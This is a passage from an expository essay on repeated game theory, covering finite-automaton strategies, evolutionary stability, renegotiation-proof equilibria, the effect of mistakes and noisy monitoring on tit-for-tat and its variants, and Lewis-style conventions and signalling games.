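Hernández and Solan get the opposite result by changing two other assumptions. In their model, memory reduces a player's payoff, though by an amount that shrinks towards zero, and players can choose their machines at random. The players begin with a punishment, follow a long fixed sequence of moves, and then settle into the pattern that gives the target payoffs, reusing some states from the long sequence. A reused state has to accept two different moves from the partner, so a partner who knew which states were reused could exploit them. Finding out would take a much larger machine, and the extra memory would reduce the partner's payoff by more than the exploitation would add.

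With both changes, essentially every payoff in the kite becomes an equilibrium payoff again, so penalizing memory isn't enough on its own to rule many of them out. Hernández and Solan note that random choice can also describe a population whose members use different machines of the same size. On that reading, a mixed population of fairly simple individuals could sustain almost any of these payoffs, so simplicity may not narrow the range of norms.

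Limiting the size of machines, instead of penalizing it, can also widen the range of equilibrium payoffs. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* studies two-player games with a known number of rounds. As the number of rounds grows, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the full set of feasible and individually rational payoffs, provided that both size limits are at least as large as the number of rounds and one of them grows more slowly than exponentially. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes cooperation possible even though both players know which round is last.

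### Whether evolution favours the efficient machines

A population could also settle on a strategy because those who use it do well and others copy them. Biologists call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, once a population uses it, a small group of newcomers using a different strategy can't spread. For machines, the result depends on exactly when their size enters the comparison.

Suppose 1% of a population of constant defectors switches to grim trigger. In the long run, a grim player averages 1 against a defector and 3 against another grim player. With random matching, grim players therefore average about 1.02 and defectors 1. But grim trigger is more complex, since it has two states and constant defection has one.

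*Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1991) modified the usual definition of stability. The modified version compares average payoffs across the whole population and uses the number of states only to break ties, as *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) explains. Grim trigger's average payoff of 1.02 beats constant defection's 1, so constant defection isn't stable. Binmore and Samuelson conclude that only utilitarian outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, survive. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperation in almost every round. One population that survives in their analysis consists entirely of "tat-for-tit" machines, which start by defecting and cooperate only after both sides have defected.

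*Efficiency in evolutionary games* makes a related argument for why inefficient populations are vulnerable to newcomers. A newcomer with a costless signal, the "secret handshake", can cooperate more productively with those who give the signal and behave like everyone else towards those who don't. In a repeated game, an unusual opening move can serve as the signal. Grim trigger's opening cooperation does roughly this among defectors.

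Volij instead applies the standard definition, which counts machine size in each encounter before averaging across encounters, and finds that constant defection is the only stable strategy. If newcomers playing grim make up one per cent of the population, 99 per cent of their encounters are with defectors. In those encounters they earn the same average payoff as a defector but use an extra state. If the group of newcomers is small enough, these tiny disadvantages outweigh the gain from meeting one another.

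Volij also shows how constant defection can displace any machine with at least two states. Newcomers could use a machine that has the same states and makes the same moves but ignores what its partner does. Nobody can tell the two machines apart, so nothing stops the newcomers from spreading. But constant defection is a best reply to a machine that never reacts, and it needs fewer states. In a separate learning model with a limit on machine size, people observe a sample of the machines that others used in the previous period and adopt a best reply. Volij proves that everyone in this model eventually defects.

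So the same game and the same count of states lead to efficient cooperation under one definition and to constant defection under the other. Volij discusses a third definition, from Cooper in 1996, which requires only that newcomers can't do better than the existing population. It allows almost any average payoff between mutual defection and full cooperation, so it is another folk theorem. Binmore and Samuelson's definition suits cases where payoffs drive imitation and complexity hardly matters. Volij's makes more sense if using a complicated strategy leaves someone noticeably worse off.

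Simulations also show how much the type of penalty matters. *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* describes a population of machines that played a finitely repeated game and evolved under a genetic algorithm, which copies and varies the more successful machines. The population defected frequently at first but came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when the researchers penalised machines for their size, but not when they penalised them for how often they switched states.

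This difference makes sense because a pair of grim-trigger machines never switches states while both cooperate, so their unused threat incurs no switching penalty. The turn-taking machines switch every round and would be penalised each time. A penalty on the number of states therefore favours turn-taking over steady cooperation, while a penalty on switching favours steady cooperation. These were simulated machines, and people might find other things hard, such as remembering a rule or watching a partner closely.

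### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

A strategy may be easy to follow but hard to discover. With two players, computers can efficiently find an equilibrium of any repeated game using the construction behind the folk theorem. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows that this is not generally true with three or more players. Finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is as hard as finding one in an arbitrary one-shot game with two players. That problem is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally fast method.

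Their proof adds an interfering onlooker, the kibitzer, to a one-shot game. In each round the kibitzer picks one of the original players and suggests a different move. If the suggestion would have earned that player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference.

Suppose two fishers both choose the site worth 8 and get 4 each. The kibitzer could tell one of them to try the site worth 6, and would collect the gain of 2. If the fishers had divided the sites between them, no suggestion could earn the kibitzer anything. In general, the original players can deny the kibitzer any profit only by playing a Nash equilibrium of their own game. Every equilibrium of the repeated game with the kibitzer therefore yields an equilibrium of the original game, so an efficient method for finding equilibria in repeated games would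 also find them in one-shot games.

Borgs and colleagues also conclude that, if the usual assumptions about PPAD are right, any efficient general method of play for three or more players will fail to be a best reply to itself in some games. In those games, a player whose opponents all used the method would do better with a different one. This weakens the idea that good learners will reach equilibrium in any situation just by reasoning well enough.

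Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but reject its conclusion. If players have limited computing power, they argue, an equilibrium only has to withstand departures that such players could compute. They also let players remember earlier calculations. Under these assumptions, and assuming that secure public-key encryption is possible, they find approximate equilibria efficiently:

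1. Everyone repeats a fixed sequence of moves.
2. If one player departs from it, the others use their own moves in the game to send encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number.
3. They use this number to coordinate apparently random punishments, which the offender can't predict.

To make the threat credible, a second version limits how long the punishment lasts and changes the encryption keys regularly. A fishing community wouldn't deal with thieves this way, but the method does counter the general claim that limited players can't find equilibria. It doesn't explain which equilibrium they would find, because it works for many different fixed sequences and the players have to be using the same one before it can start.

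### Why short rules still come in several versions

A stronger preference for simplicity doesn't produce a single cooperative norm. If players chose the equilibrium with the fewest states in the prisoner's dilemma, they would always defect. If they allow two states, they can take turns, but either Row or Column could go first. Swapping the players' roles leaves the number of states, transitions and switches unchanged, so any measure that treats the players alike gives the two villages' opposite customs the same score.

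The fishing game with sites worth 8 and 6 has the same difficulty. Fixed plots need one state per fisher, and swapping sites daily needs two. Rubinstein's preference for smaller machines eliminates neither. A fisher whose partner swaps every day averages 7 by swapping as well, but only 6 by staying on the better site, so the second state is worth keeping. Insisting on the simplest rule could rule out swapping, but would still leave open who gets the better site.

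The number of states a machine needs also depends on how the players describe their moves. At Alanya, a machine that outputs the name of a site each day would need a separate state for every site in the rotation. If "move one site east" counts as a single move, one state is enough until January. Two populations that both strongly prefer simple rules could still adopt different ones because they started with different ideas of what counts as a single move.

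## Renegotiation and error as limits on which norms survive

Grim trigger is vulnerable to renegotiation. If Row defects once, both players are supposed to defect forever and earn 1 point a round, but they could agree to overlook the breach and go back to earning 3. Column has no reason to refuse, since Column loses as much from the punishment as Row does. But if both players expect to forgive, Row can take 5 points now and still get 3 in every later round, so the threat no longer deters defection.

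Subgame perfection does not account for this because it only rules out punishments that one player would back out of alone. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, illustrates the problem with a game that two players play twice, choosing A, B or C each time. If both choose A, they get 4 each, but either could get 5 by switching to B. If both choose B, they get 3 each, and if both choose C, they get 1 each. In either case, neither player can gain by switching alone.

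Patient players can sustain A in the first round by agreeing to play B in the second if nobody cheated and C if somebody did. A player who cheats then gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 in the second. But if the players can talk between the rounds, they will choose B over C whether or not anyone cheated. Cheating then goes unpunished, so they can't sustain A, even though it is better than B.

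### Punishments that the punisher wants to carry out

The economist Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only constant defection would survive this objection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed otherwise, and a review of the published version, *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), calls the conjecture "spectacularly wrong". The solution is a punishment that the punisher profits from. The simplest is a *penance strategy*:

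1. Both players cooperate.
2. If one of them defects, that player has to cooperate in the next round while the other defects.
3. If the offender does this, both return to cooperating. If the offender refuses, the penance starts again.

The punisher gets 5 points during the penance and would get only 3 by forgiving, so an offender who suggests skipping the penance is asking the punisher to give up 2 points.

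The offender gains 2 points by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, so defecting brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. The offender also has to be willing to do the penance. Refusing gains 1 point now, but the offender then loses 3 points by doing the penance a round later, so refusing brings no net gain if δ ≥ 1/3.

Grim trigger sustains cooperation from δ = 1/2, and players who can renegotiate need no more patience than that because they can use a longer penance. At δ = 0.6, one round is too mild, but two are enough, and the offender would still rather finish them than start again. Closer to 1/2, the players can adjust the penance by having the offender cooperate only with some probability, provided both can see how the offender randomises. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, report that renegotiation leaves the range of discount factors that sustain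 cooperation unchanged in the prisoner's dilemma. The rule "cooperate" therefore survives renegotiation, although players have to enforce it differently.

### Comparing a plan with itself and with its rivals

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned the objection into two tests. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it can never lead to two situations, one of which both players prefer to the other. Grim trigger fails because both players prefer the cooperation before a breach to the defection after it. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently reached the same definition in 1989.

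Constant defection passes the weak test because the players' prospects never change. The test therefore seems too lenient, since both players could do better by switching to cooperation backed by penance. An equilibrium is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if it passes the weak test and there is no situation in which both players would do better by switching to another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

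At δ = 0.9, the rules discussed so far do as follows:

| Rule and enforcement | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | Passes | Fails |
| Steady cooperation, grim trigger | Fails | Fails |
| Steady cooperation, one round of penance | Passes | Passes |
| Taking turns; a player who refuses to give still owes the turn | Passes | Fails |
| Row exploits Column every second round, with suitable penances | Passes | Passes |

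If players are patient enough, the weak test allows any payoffs inside the kite, so it rules out threats but no outcomes. The strong test leaves only the kite's two outer edges, which run from (1, 4⅓) to (3, 3) and on to (4⅓, 1). It rules out turn-taking, including the two villages' opposite customs, because everyone in either village would do better under steady cooperation.

But the lopsided rule survives. Column can't do better unless Row gives something up, and Row has no reason to. At δ = 0.9, a punishment of three rounds in which Column cooperates while Row defects is enough to deter Column from breaking the rule. Rubinstein's preference for simple machines, by contrast, eliminated the lopsided rule and kept turn-taking. Renegotiation removes waste but not inequality, and it doesn't determine which of two equally productive rules survives. In the fishing game with sites worth 8 and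 6, fixed plots and daily swaps both bring in 14, so switching from one to the other can't benefit both fishers.

Renegotiation has more effect in games where it's hard to punish one player without hurting the other. In the earlier example of two firms earning 18 and 9, the threat was that both would flood the market, which neither would want to do if they could talk. But the smaller firm could instead do penance by selling nothing while the larger sells 7 and earns 35. The smaller firm could make at most 6.25 by cheating during the penance, so it does better to wait and return to earning 9 under the rule.

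This division therefore passes the weak test but fails the strong one, because the firms could earn a total of 36 and both be better off. In this market, Farrell and Maskin's formulas imply that patient firms must share the full 36, with each getting more than a quarter of it. This range is much narrower than the folk theorem's, in which a firm could earn almost nothing.

In some games, renegotiation rules out cooperation altogether. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a winner gets 1 and a tie gives both players nothing. Random play gives each player an average of 1/3, and avoiding ties would raise that to 1/2. But any way of limiting one player's payoff also limits the other's, so no outcome better than random play passes the weak test.

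*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof about which payoffs pass the weak test, using slightly stricter conditions. In some games no equilibrium passes the strong test, such as when very patient firms compete on price and the firm with the lowest price gets all the customers.

David Pearce argued for a different comparison in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (Pearce, 1987). Under his definition, players won't switch to a new plan if they would later want to restart that plan in the same way. Suppose two grim players are in the middle of a punishment and one suggests starting again. The suggestion isn't credible, because the new agreement would rest on the same threat they were about to abandon. They could credibly switch to the penance strategy, because at every point in it at least one player would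 rather not start again. Grim trigger therefore fails Pearce's test too, but his definition allows some punishments that hurt both players, as long as every credible alternative would hurt them at least as much.

Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions were right for more than two players, because some players could make a new agreement without the rest. Ali and Liu (2026) have since developed a general way to study repeated games in which groups can deviate together, and they identify settings in which future rewards and punishments can deter such deviations.

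### How a bad norm can survive open proposals to replace it

The weak and strong tests assume that players will leave a plan whenever another would be better for both. *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) instead models how players propose a change. After each round, one player may get a chance to propose a new plan for the rest of the game. If the other player accepts, they both follow it. If the other player rejects it, the existing norm determines what happens next, and it can reward that player for rejecting.

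To adapt their example, suppose two coworkers, Ann and Bob, follow a wasteful rule that gives them 2 points each. Ann could propose steady cooperation, which would give them 3 each. By custom, however, if someone turns down a proposal, the two switch to a lopsided rule that gives that person about 4 and the proposer about 1.5 from then on. Bob would turn Ann down, since 4 is more than 3. Ann knows this, so she says nothing. Bob stays silent for the same reason, and they remain at 2 each even though both understand the situation perfectly and either could speak.

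How bad a norm can get depends on how much the players' interests conflict. Consider the arrangement that Row would like best, among those that give Column at least the minmax payoff. What Column gets under that arrangement is the lowest payoff that Column can be left with when proposals are frequent, and the same calculation gives Row's floor. In three games this works out very differently:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Row's favourite arrangement leaves Column with 1, the minmax payoff. Open proposals therefore eliminate essentially nothing that the folk theorem allows.
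- **The fishing game with sites worth 8 and 6.** Each fisher's favourite arrangement leaves the other with 6. Two fishers who sometimes crowd the same site could go on averaging just over 6 each, when they could have had 7, but they couldn't do worse than that. Without proposals, each could end up with little more than 5.1.
- **A game in which both players want the same outcome.** Only that outcome survives, because nobody could gain by rejecting it.

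Letting people pay each other can make it harder to agree on improvements, because the group can then fine anyone who proposes a change and give the money to whoever rejects it. Economists usually expect payments to make such agreement easier.

Safronov and Strulovici's conclusion depends on people holding a proposal against the person who made it. Earlier work by Joel Watson and David Miller implies that people reach an efficient agreement if a failed negotiation has no effect on what happens afterwards and they can pay each other freely. Which assumption is right probably varies. Someone who questions a tradition can lose status for it, whereas business partners may be able to discuss new terms without ill feeling.

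People may also fail to renegotiate even when nothing deters them. In an experiment on promises and trust, many subjects didn't renegotiate even though doing so had no strategic downside (Krupka, Leider and Jiang, *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*). Theories that assume people will take every chance to improve on a norm therefore probably rule out too many norms.

### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

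So far we have assumed that players in every equilibrium carry out their plans perfectly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the endless alternation described earlier begins. *Path of intuitive compassion to transform conflicts into enduring peace and prosperity* calls this a "death spiral", in which players' payoffs average 2.5.

Another mistake can end the alternation. If the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, steady cooperation resumes. If the player who was about to cooperate defects instead, both defect until another mistake restarts the alternation. The two mistakes are equally likely, so in the long run the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter with both cooperating and a quarter with both defecting. Their average payoff is 2.5/2 + 3/4 + 1/4, or 2.25, the same as if each chose moves by tossing a coin.

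This holds however rare mistakes are, provided the game lasts long enough. If each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time, the first mistake comes after about fifty rounds on average. A game with δ = 0.9 lasts only ten rounds on average, so most pairs of players would finish it without a mistake.

One repair is *generous tit-for-tat*, which sometimes cooperates after a defection. If players forgive a quarter of defections, a mistake leads to three retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. More forgiveness ends the retaliation sooner but makes deliberate defection less risky. A player who defects once gains 2 points and risks losing 3 in the next round, so at δ = 0.9 the partner can forgive only about 26% of defections before deliberate defection becomes profitable. The threat to retaliate still isn't credible, because below that limit a player who is due to retaliate would do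 better to forgive every time.

Another repair is *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last move after getting 5 or 3 and changes it after getting 1 or 0. If Row defects by mistake, Row gets 5 and defects again, while Column gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch, so they cooperate again two rounds after the mistake.

With these payoffs, however, the punishment is slightly too weak. A deliberate defector gains 2 points and then loses 2 in the round of mutual defection that follows, so the defector comes out ahead at every δ below 1. If mutual cooperation gave each player 4 points instead of 3, the gain would be 1 and the loss 3, and a δ of 1/3 would be enough to deter defection. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* notes that win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if cooperation is sufficiently beneficial and errors are sufficiently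 rare. But the strategy fails the weak test of renegotiation at any δ, because both players would rather skip the round in which they punish each other.

The penance strategy avoids both problems. After a mistake, the offender spends one round making amends, so each player gets 5 points over two rounds instead of 6. With mistakes on 1% of moves, each player averages about 2.98 points per round. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a four-state relative of tit-for-tat that recovers in a similar way. If Alice defects by mistake, she and Bob both defect in the next round. She then cooperates while he defects, after which both cooperate.

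Whether players move at the same time also matters. When they take turns, every stable cooperative strategy that depends only on the last round has to randomise, and none is evolutionarily stable. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* compares 26 simple strategies in such a game with errors. Forgiver retaliates once and then tries to cooperate again. Two Forgiver players score about 175 each, compared with about 107 for two win-stay, lose-shift players and about 105 for two tit-for-tat players. But only constant defection and grim trigger are strictly the best replies to themselves, so the strategies that recover best from mistakes are not necessarily the hardest to displace.

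### When nobody can be sure who cheated

Some mistakes are visible to everyone, but often people see only the consequences of an action. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's sales. A low price could mean that a firm oversold or that demand was weak. The firms respond with a price war of fixed length and then go back to limiting their sales. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so every firm can infer that weak demand caused the low price, but they still have to carry out the price war, because otherwise cheating would become profitable.

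The prisoner's dilemma shows how much players lose this way. Suppose Row and Column can't observe each other's moves and see only a shared signal, which is bad 10% of the time if both cooperate and 60% of the time if one of them defects. The points in the table are now averages.

Defecting gains 2 points and raises the chance of a bad signal by 50 percentage points. To deter defection, a bad signal has to make each player lose at least 4 points in later rounds. But the signal is bad in one round out of ten even when both cooperate, so they lose an average of 0.4 points a round. If both players suffer equally after a bad signal, the most they can average is therefore 2.6. They also need δ of at least 0.71, whereas 0.5 would be enough if they could see each other's moves. Noise therefore reduces what players with a given level of patience can achieve.

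More patience doesn't raise the 2.6, because false alarms are just as common and the punishment has to take away just as many points. The folk theorem that Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin proved for noisy evidence avoids this limit by having the players respond to clues about who cheated. If the evidence points to Row, Row does a little worse in future and Column a little better. A false alarm then mostly transfers points from one player to the other, whereas a price war would destroy them. As the players become more patient, each transfer becomes smaller relative to their average payoffs, and they can get as close as they like to any outcome in the kite.

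Renegotiation also threatens such transfers less than it threatens price wars. After a bad signal in a cartel, every firm would gain by calling off the price war, and no firm has cheated. When the evidence favours Column, however, Column would lose the transfer by letting Row off.

In large groups, cooperation depends on how much information about people's actions the monitoring system can carry per person (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2023). If this capacity is much smaller than the rate at which people discount the future, cooperation is impossible. If it's much larger, a folk theorem holds for a certain class of monitoring systems. A group that can only reward or punish everyone together needs far more favourable conditions. A village that can trace an empty fishing ground to one boat can therefore sustain many more norms than one that can only close the fishery for everyone.

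### Evolution with and without mistakes

As in Volij's argument, newcomers who behave exactly like everyone else can spread in a population that never makes mistakes. For example, unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players. At δ = 0.9, everyone gets a total of 30. A constant defector would get 14 from each tit-for-tat player but 50 from each unconditional cooperator, so a defector does better than the others once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population.

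Mistakes expose the differences between these strategies. Robert Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can therefore make a strategy evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cause every possible history to occur occasionally, so a newcomer who responds to one of them less well than everyone else eventually gets a lower payoff. One of his examples was a contrite version of tit-for-tat, in which a player who defects by mistake accepts the retaliation without defecting in return, much as in the penance strategy. *Super-additive cooperation* likewise notes that mistakes can stabilise one cooperative strategy out of many by reducing drift.

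Errors don't stabilise every cooperative strategy. In the alternating game with errors, an unconditional cooperator scores about 177 against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat scores 105 against itself. Unconditional cooperators would therefore spread among tit-for-tat players faster than they would by chance. Constant defection remains a strict best reply to itself, so errors can protect bad norms as well as good ones.

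Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin argued in 1990 that this protection is limited when games are very long and mistakes very rare. They found that, if strategies also have limited complexity, only nearly efficient outcomes are evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma. An unusual response to a rare mistake can serve as a secret handshake that lets players with the same strategy recognize each other. This makes mutual cooperation more likely, but only if players care almost entirely about the distant future. With ordinary discounting, the mistake may come too late for the signal to help much.

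Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen found that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, no strategy can resist every chain of invasions if another round is likely enough. A strategy that behaves just like the existing one can drift in, and its presence then allows another to spread. For example, unconditional cooperation can drift into a population playing tit-for-tat, which then allows defection to spread.

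Chains can also lead out of defection. Suppose some members of a population of defectors start by defecting and then copy their partner. Among defectors they always defect, so they earn the same as everyone else and can become more common by chance. Once they are common enough, someone who always cooperates does better than a defector, because cooperation earns 0 in the first round against them and 3 in every round after that. A population could therefore move repeatedly between cooperation and defection without any change in its circumstances, and its norm at any moment would depend on which newcomers happened to arrive and in what order.

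## Conventions and signalling systems: the view that history decides

David Hume explained conventions in the eighteenth century with the example of two men in a rowing boat, who have to pull together to get anywhere and usually do so without promising each other anything. He thought that property, money and language arose in a similar way. A quick stroke would serve the rowers as well as a slow one if both kept to it. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2008) calls the stroke they settle on a cultural artifact, because it could have been different without either man being irrational. On this view, a group's past mostly explains its norm, since people follow the norm because others already did.

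Hume's account also avoids circularity. Bertrand Russell pointed out that people without a language could hardly have met to agree on one. At least some conventions must therefore have started without an agreement.

### What makes a regularity a convention

The philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's idea into an exact definition in 1969. He started from *coordination problems*, in which people can fit their actions together for mutual benefit in more than one way. Two friends meeting for dinner might not care which of two restaurants they go to, as long as they both go to the same one. When a phone call is cut off, one caller should ring back while the other waits, but each would rather wait. The fishing game with sites worth 8 and 6 is like the phone call, since the fishers need to separate but both want the better site.

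According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis held that a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if five things are true and are common knowledge among them:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
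4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as all but one already do.
5. Everyone would feel the same about some other regularity, incompatible with this one, if all but one conformed to that instead.

The fourth condition requires more than a Nash equilibrium. Where others keep right, a driver wants to keep right himself and also wants the oncoming driver to do so. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary in the sense that an alternative, such as driving on the left, would also have worked. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

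A convention might begin by chance, by agreement or because one option stands out. Each time people coordinate successfully, they have another reason to expect the same behaviour next time, until the precedent is so strong that nobody seriously considers the alternatives.

Critics have objected most to the phrase "common knowledge". A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked where people would get such knowledge. In *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, Huttegger (2007) develops the objection that people may need to communicate before they can know this much about each other, in which case Lewis would be explaining language by assuming something very like it. Tyler Burge raised a different objection by imagining an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only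 possible one. Its members don't know that the fifth condition holds, yet their language is surely conventional.

Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden defend Lewis with a less strict reading, on which people only need reason to believe that they share certain background information and ways of drawing conclusions from it. Huttegger replies that this shared ground also needs explaining. Common knowledge seems unnecessary in any case. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) showed that people can learn to coordinate without it if they see part of what others did in the past and usually choose the best reply to what they saw.

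Precedent has its own weakness, which Sugden has raised against nearly all models of learning. Suppose Ann has fished the better site every day in May. She may conclude that the site is hers, while Bob concludes that it is hers in May and his in June. Both conclusions fit what has happened so far. History can therefore settle a convention only if people already agree about which patterns are natural to continue, and reaching that agreement is another coordination problem.

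The same difficulty affects more sophisticated learners. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players of a repeated game who keep revising their beliefs about each other's whole strategies will almost always end up close to Nash equilibrium play. This partly answers the complaint that the folk theorems don't explain how anyone reaches an equilibrium. But the proof assumes, roughly, that each player starts out giving some probability to the strategies the others actually use. Critics see no reason why players who don't know each other would have such well-matched expectations.

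### Signals with no meaning of their own

Lewis used a simple game to show how signals could acquire meaning without prior agreement. Suppose a lookout on a hill can see whether the fish are to the east or west, which are equally likely. The crew in the boat below can't see the fish, but they can see whether the lookout raises a red or a white flag. If the crew sail the right way, both sides get 1, and otherwise both get 0.

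The lookout has four possible strategies and so does the crew. Their average payoffs, which are always the same for both sides, are as follows:

| Lookout | Crew: red east, white west | Crew: red west, white east | Crew: always east | Crew: always west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red for east, white for west** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **White for east, red for west** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Always red** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
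| **Always white** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two combinations that give a payoff of 1 are the *signalling systems*. In one, red means east, and in the other, red means west. Nothing about the colour favours either meaning, because swapping the flags throughout leaves every payoff unchanged. But both sides do better with either system than with none, and once a system is established, anyone who departs from it while the other side keeps to it does worse.

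The game also has four *pooling equilibria*, in which the lookout always raises the same flag (red or white) and the crew always sail the same way (east or west). Each gives a payoff of only 1/2, but neither side can improve on it alone, because the crew learn nothing from a flag that never changes and the lookout can't help a crew who ignore it.

The zeros in the table show what happens when the two conventions meet. If a lookout from a village where red means east signals to a crew from a village where red means west, the boat goes the wrong way every time. The crew would do better to ignore the flag and guess. The signal fails even though both villages have converged on the same payoffs and understand what signals are for.

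### How populations reach a code, and where they get stuck

Skyrms proposed an evolutionary explanation of such codes, which requires neither common knowledge nor a signal that stands out. The standard model is the *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when the strategy earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. The growth can represent reproduction, or people imitating those who do well.

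Huttegger studied a large population in which each person is a sender half the time and a receiver half the time. With two equally likely states, the population reaches a signalling system from almost every starting mixture of strategies. Equally large sets of starting mixtures lead to each of the two systems, so the starting mixture decides which one the population gets. Skyrms describes this as a matter of chance rather than salience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Justin Bruner and colleagues in which people in small groups playing signalling games behaved much as the replicator dynamics predict.

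The population can get stuck if one state is more likely than the other. Suppose the fish are to the east nine days out of ten. Half the lookouts always fly red, the other half always fly white, and all the crews sail east whatever the flag, so they are right 90% of the time. A newcomer who reads red as east and white as west will be right 90% of the time with the first group of lookouts but only 10% with the second, or 50% overall. As a lookout, the newcomer does no better than anyone else because the crews ignore the flags. A few such newcomers would die out, although everyone would be right every time if the whole population used their code.

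With three or more states, populations can also settle on a partly useful code, even if all the states are equally likely. Suppose the fish can be east, west or offshore, and there is also a blue flag. Lookouts all fly red for both east and west. For offshore, some fly white and others fly blue. Crews take white and blue to mean offshore, and when they see red, some go east and some go west. On average, crews go to the right place two times out of three.

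Using blue for west would be the obvious improvement, but a lookout who tried this alone would send crews offshore, and a crew who tried it alone would misread the lookouts who use blue for offshore. In *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, Pawlowitsch (2008) finds that populations can be trapped in this way with two signals for one event, like synonyms, or one signal for two events, like homonyms. Her earlier working paper, *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (Pawlowitsch, 2006), shows that some defects can't last. For example, a signal can't stay unused while there is an event that receivers never infer.

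These traps are fragile. In the two-flag example, the share of lookouts who fly red doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so it can drift. If it reached 100%, someone who read red as east and white as west would do as well as everyone else when receiving, and better when dealing with others who used the same code. The code could then spread. Huttegger's simulations suggest that regular mutation also helps populations out of such traps, and Skyrms reports in *Signals* that even a tiny amount of uniform mutation reduces a line of pooling equilibria to a single point.

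Evolution gives fairly good reason to expect separate populations to develop signals when their members have the same interests, but no reason to expect the signals to match.

### Whether rare mistakes erase history

Under the replicator dynamics, a population that has reached a signalling system keeps it. Young's paper and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) consider what happens if people keep making occasional mistakes. Enough mistakes at the same time can move a population from one convention to another, and some conventions take more mistakes to leave than others. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in the convention that is hardest to leave, wherever it started. Economists call such a convention *stochastically stable*.

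The usual illustration is the stag hunt, a game based on an example of Rousseau's. A stag takes two hunters, but anyone can catch a hare alone. Bokrantz, in an essay on Young's model, uses these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Everyone prefers the first, but stag is the riskier choice. If a share p of the group hunts stag, a stag hunter expects a payoff of 4p and a hare hunter expects 2 + p, so stag is better only if p is more than two-thirds. Hare is *risk-dominant*, meaning that it is the better choice for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt either. That person would expect 2.5 from hare and 2 from stag.

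Suppose ten hunters each choose the best reply to what the group did last season, except that each has a 1% chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If they all normally hunt stag, four mistakes in one season are enough to make hare the best reply. This happens about once in 500,000 seasons. Switching back from hare to stag takes seven mistakes in one season, which happens about once in 860 billion seasons. In the very long run, the group therefore hunts hare almost all the time and gets half of what it could get by hunting stag.

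If norms change this way, separate populations in the same situation would eventually converge on the safer norm, whatever their histories and even if that norm is the worse one.

This is a weak prediction about human groups of this kind because it takes so long to come true. Ten hunters who start with stag can expect to keep hunting it for half a million years. A hundred hunters would need to make 34 mistakes in one season to stop, which would probably not happen in the lifetime of the universe. Over any period that matters to the hunters, the group's starting point determines what they hunt.

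The wait can be much shorter if people respond only to those near them, as when the hundred hunters stand in a ring and each considers only the two neighbours. If one neighbour hunts hare, the chance of a stag-hunting partner is only a half, so hare is the better choice. Two adjacent hunters who both hunt hare by mistake will therefore keep doing so, and their neighbours will join them the following season. Two adjacent mistakes happen about once in a hundred seasons, and hare hunting can then spread around the whole ring within about fifty more. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (2000) makes the general point that evolution is faster when it can proceed in small steps.

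How much history matters therefore depends on who attends to whom and on whether the alternatives differ in risk. The two flag codes are equally risky because each is the mirror image of the other, so rare mistakes would move a population back and forth between them without favouring either.

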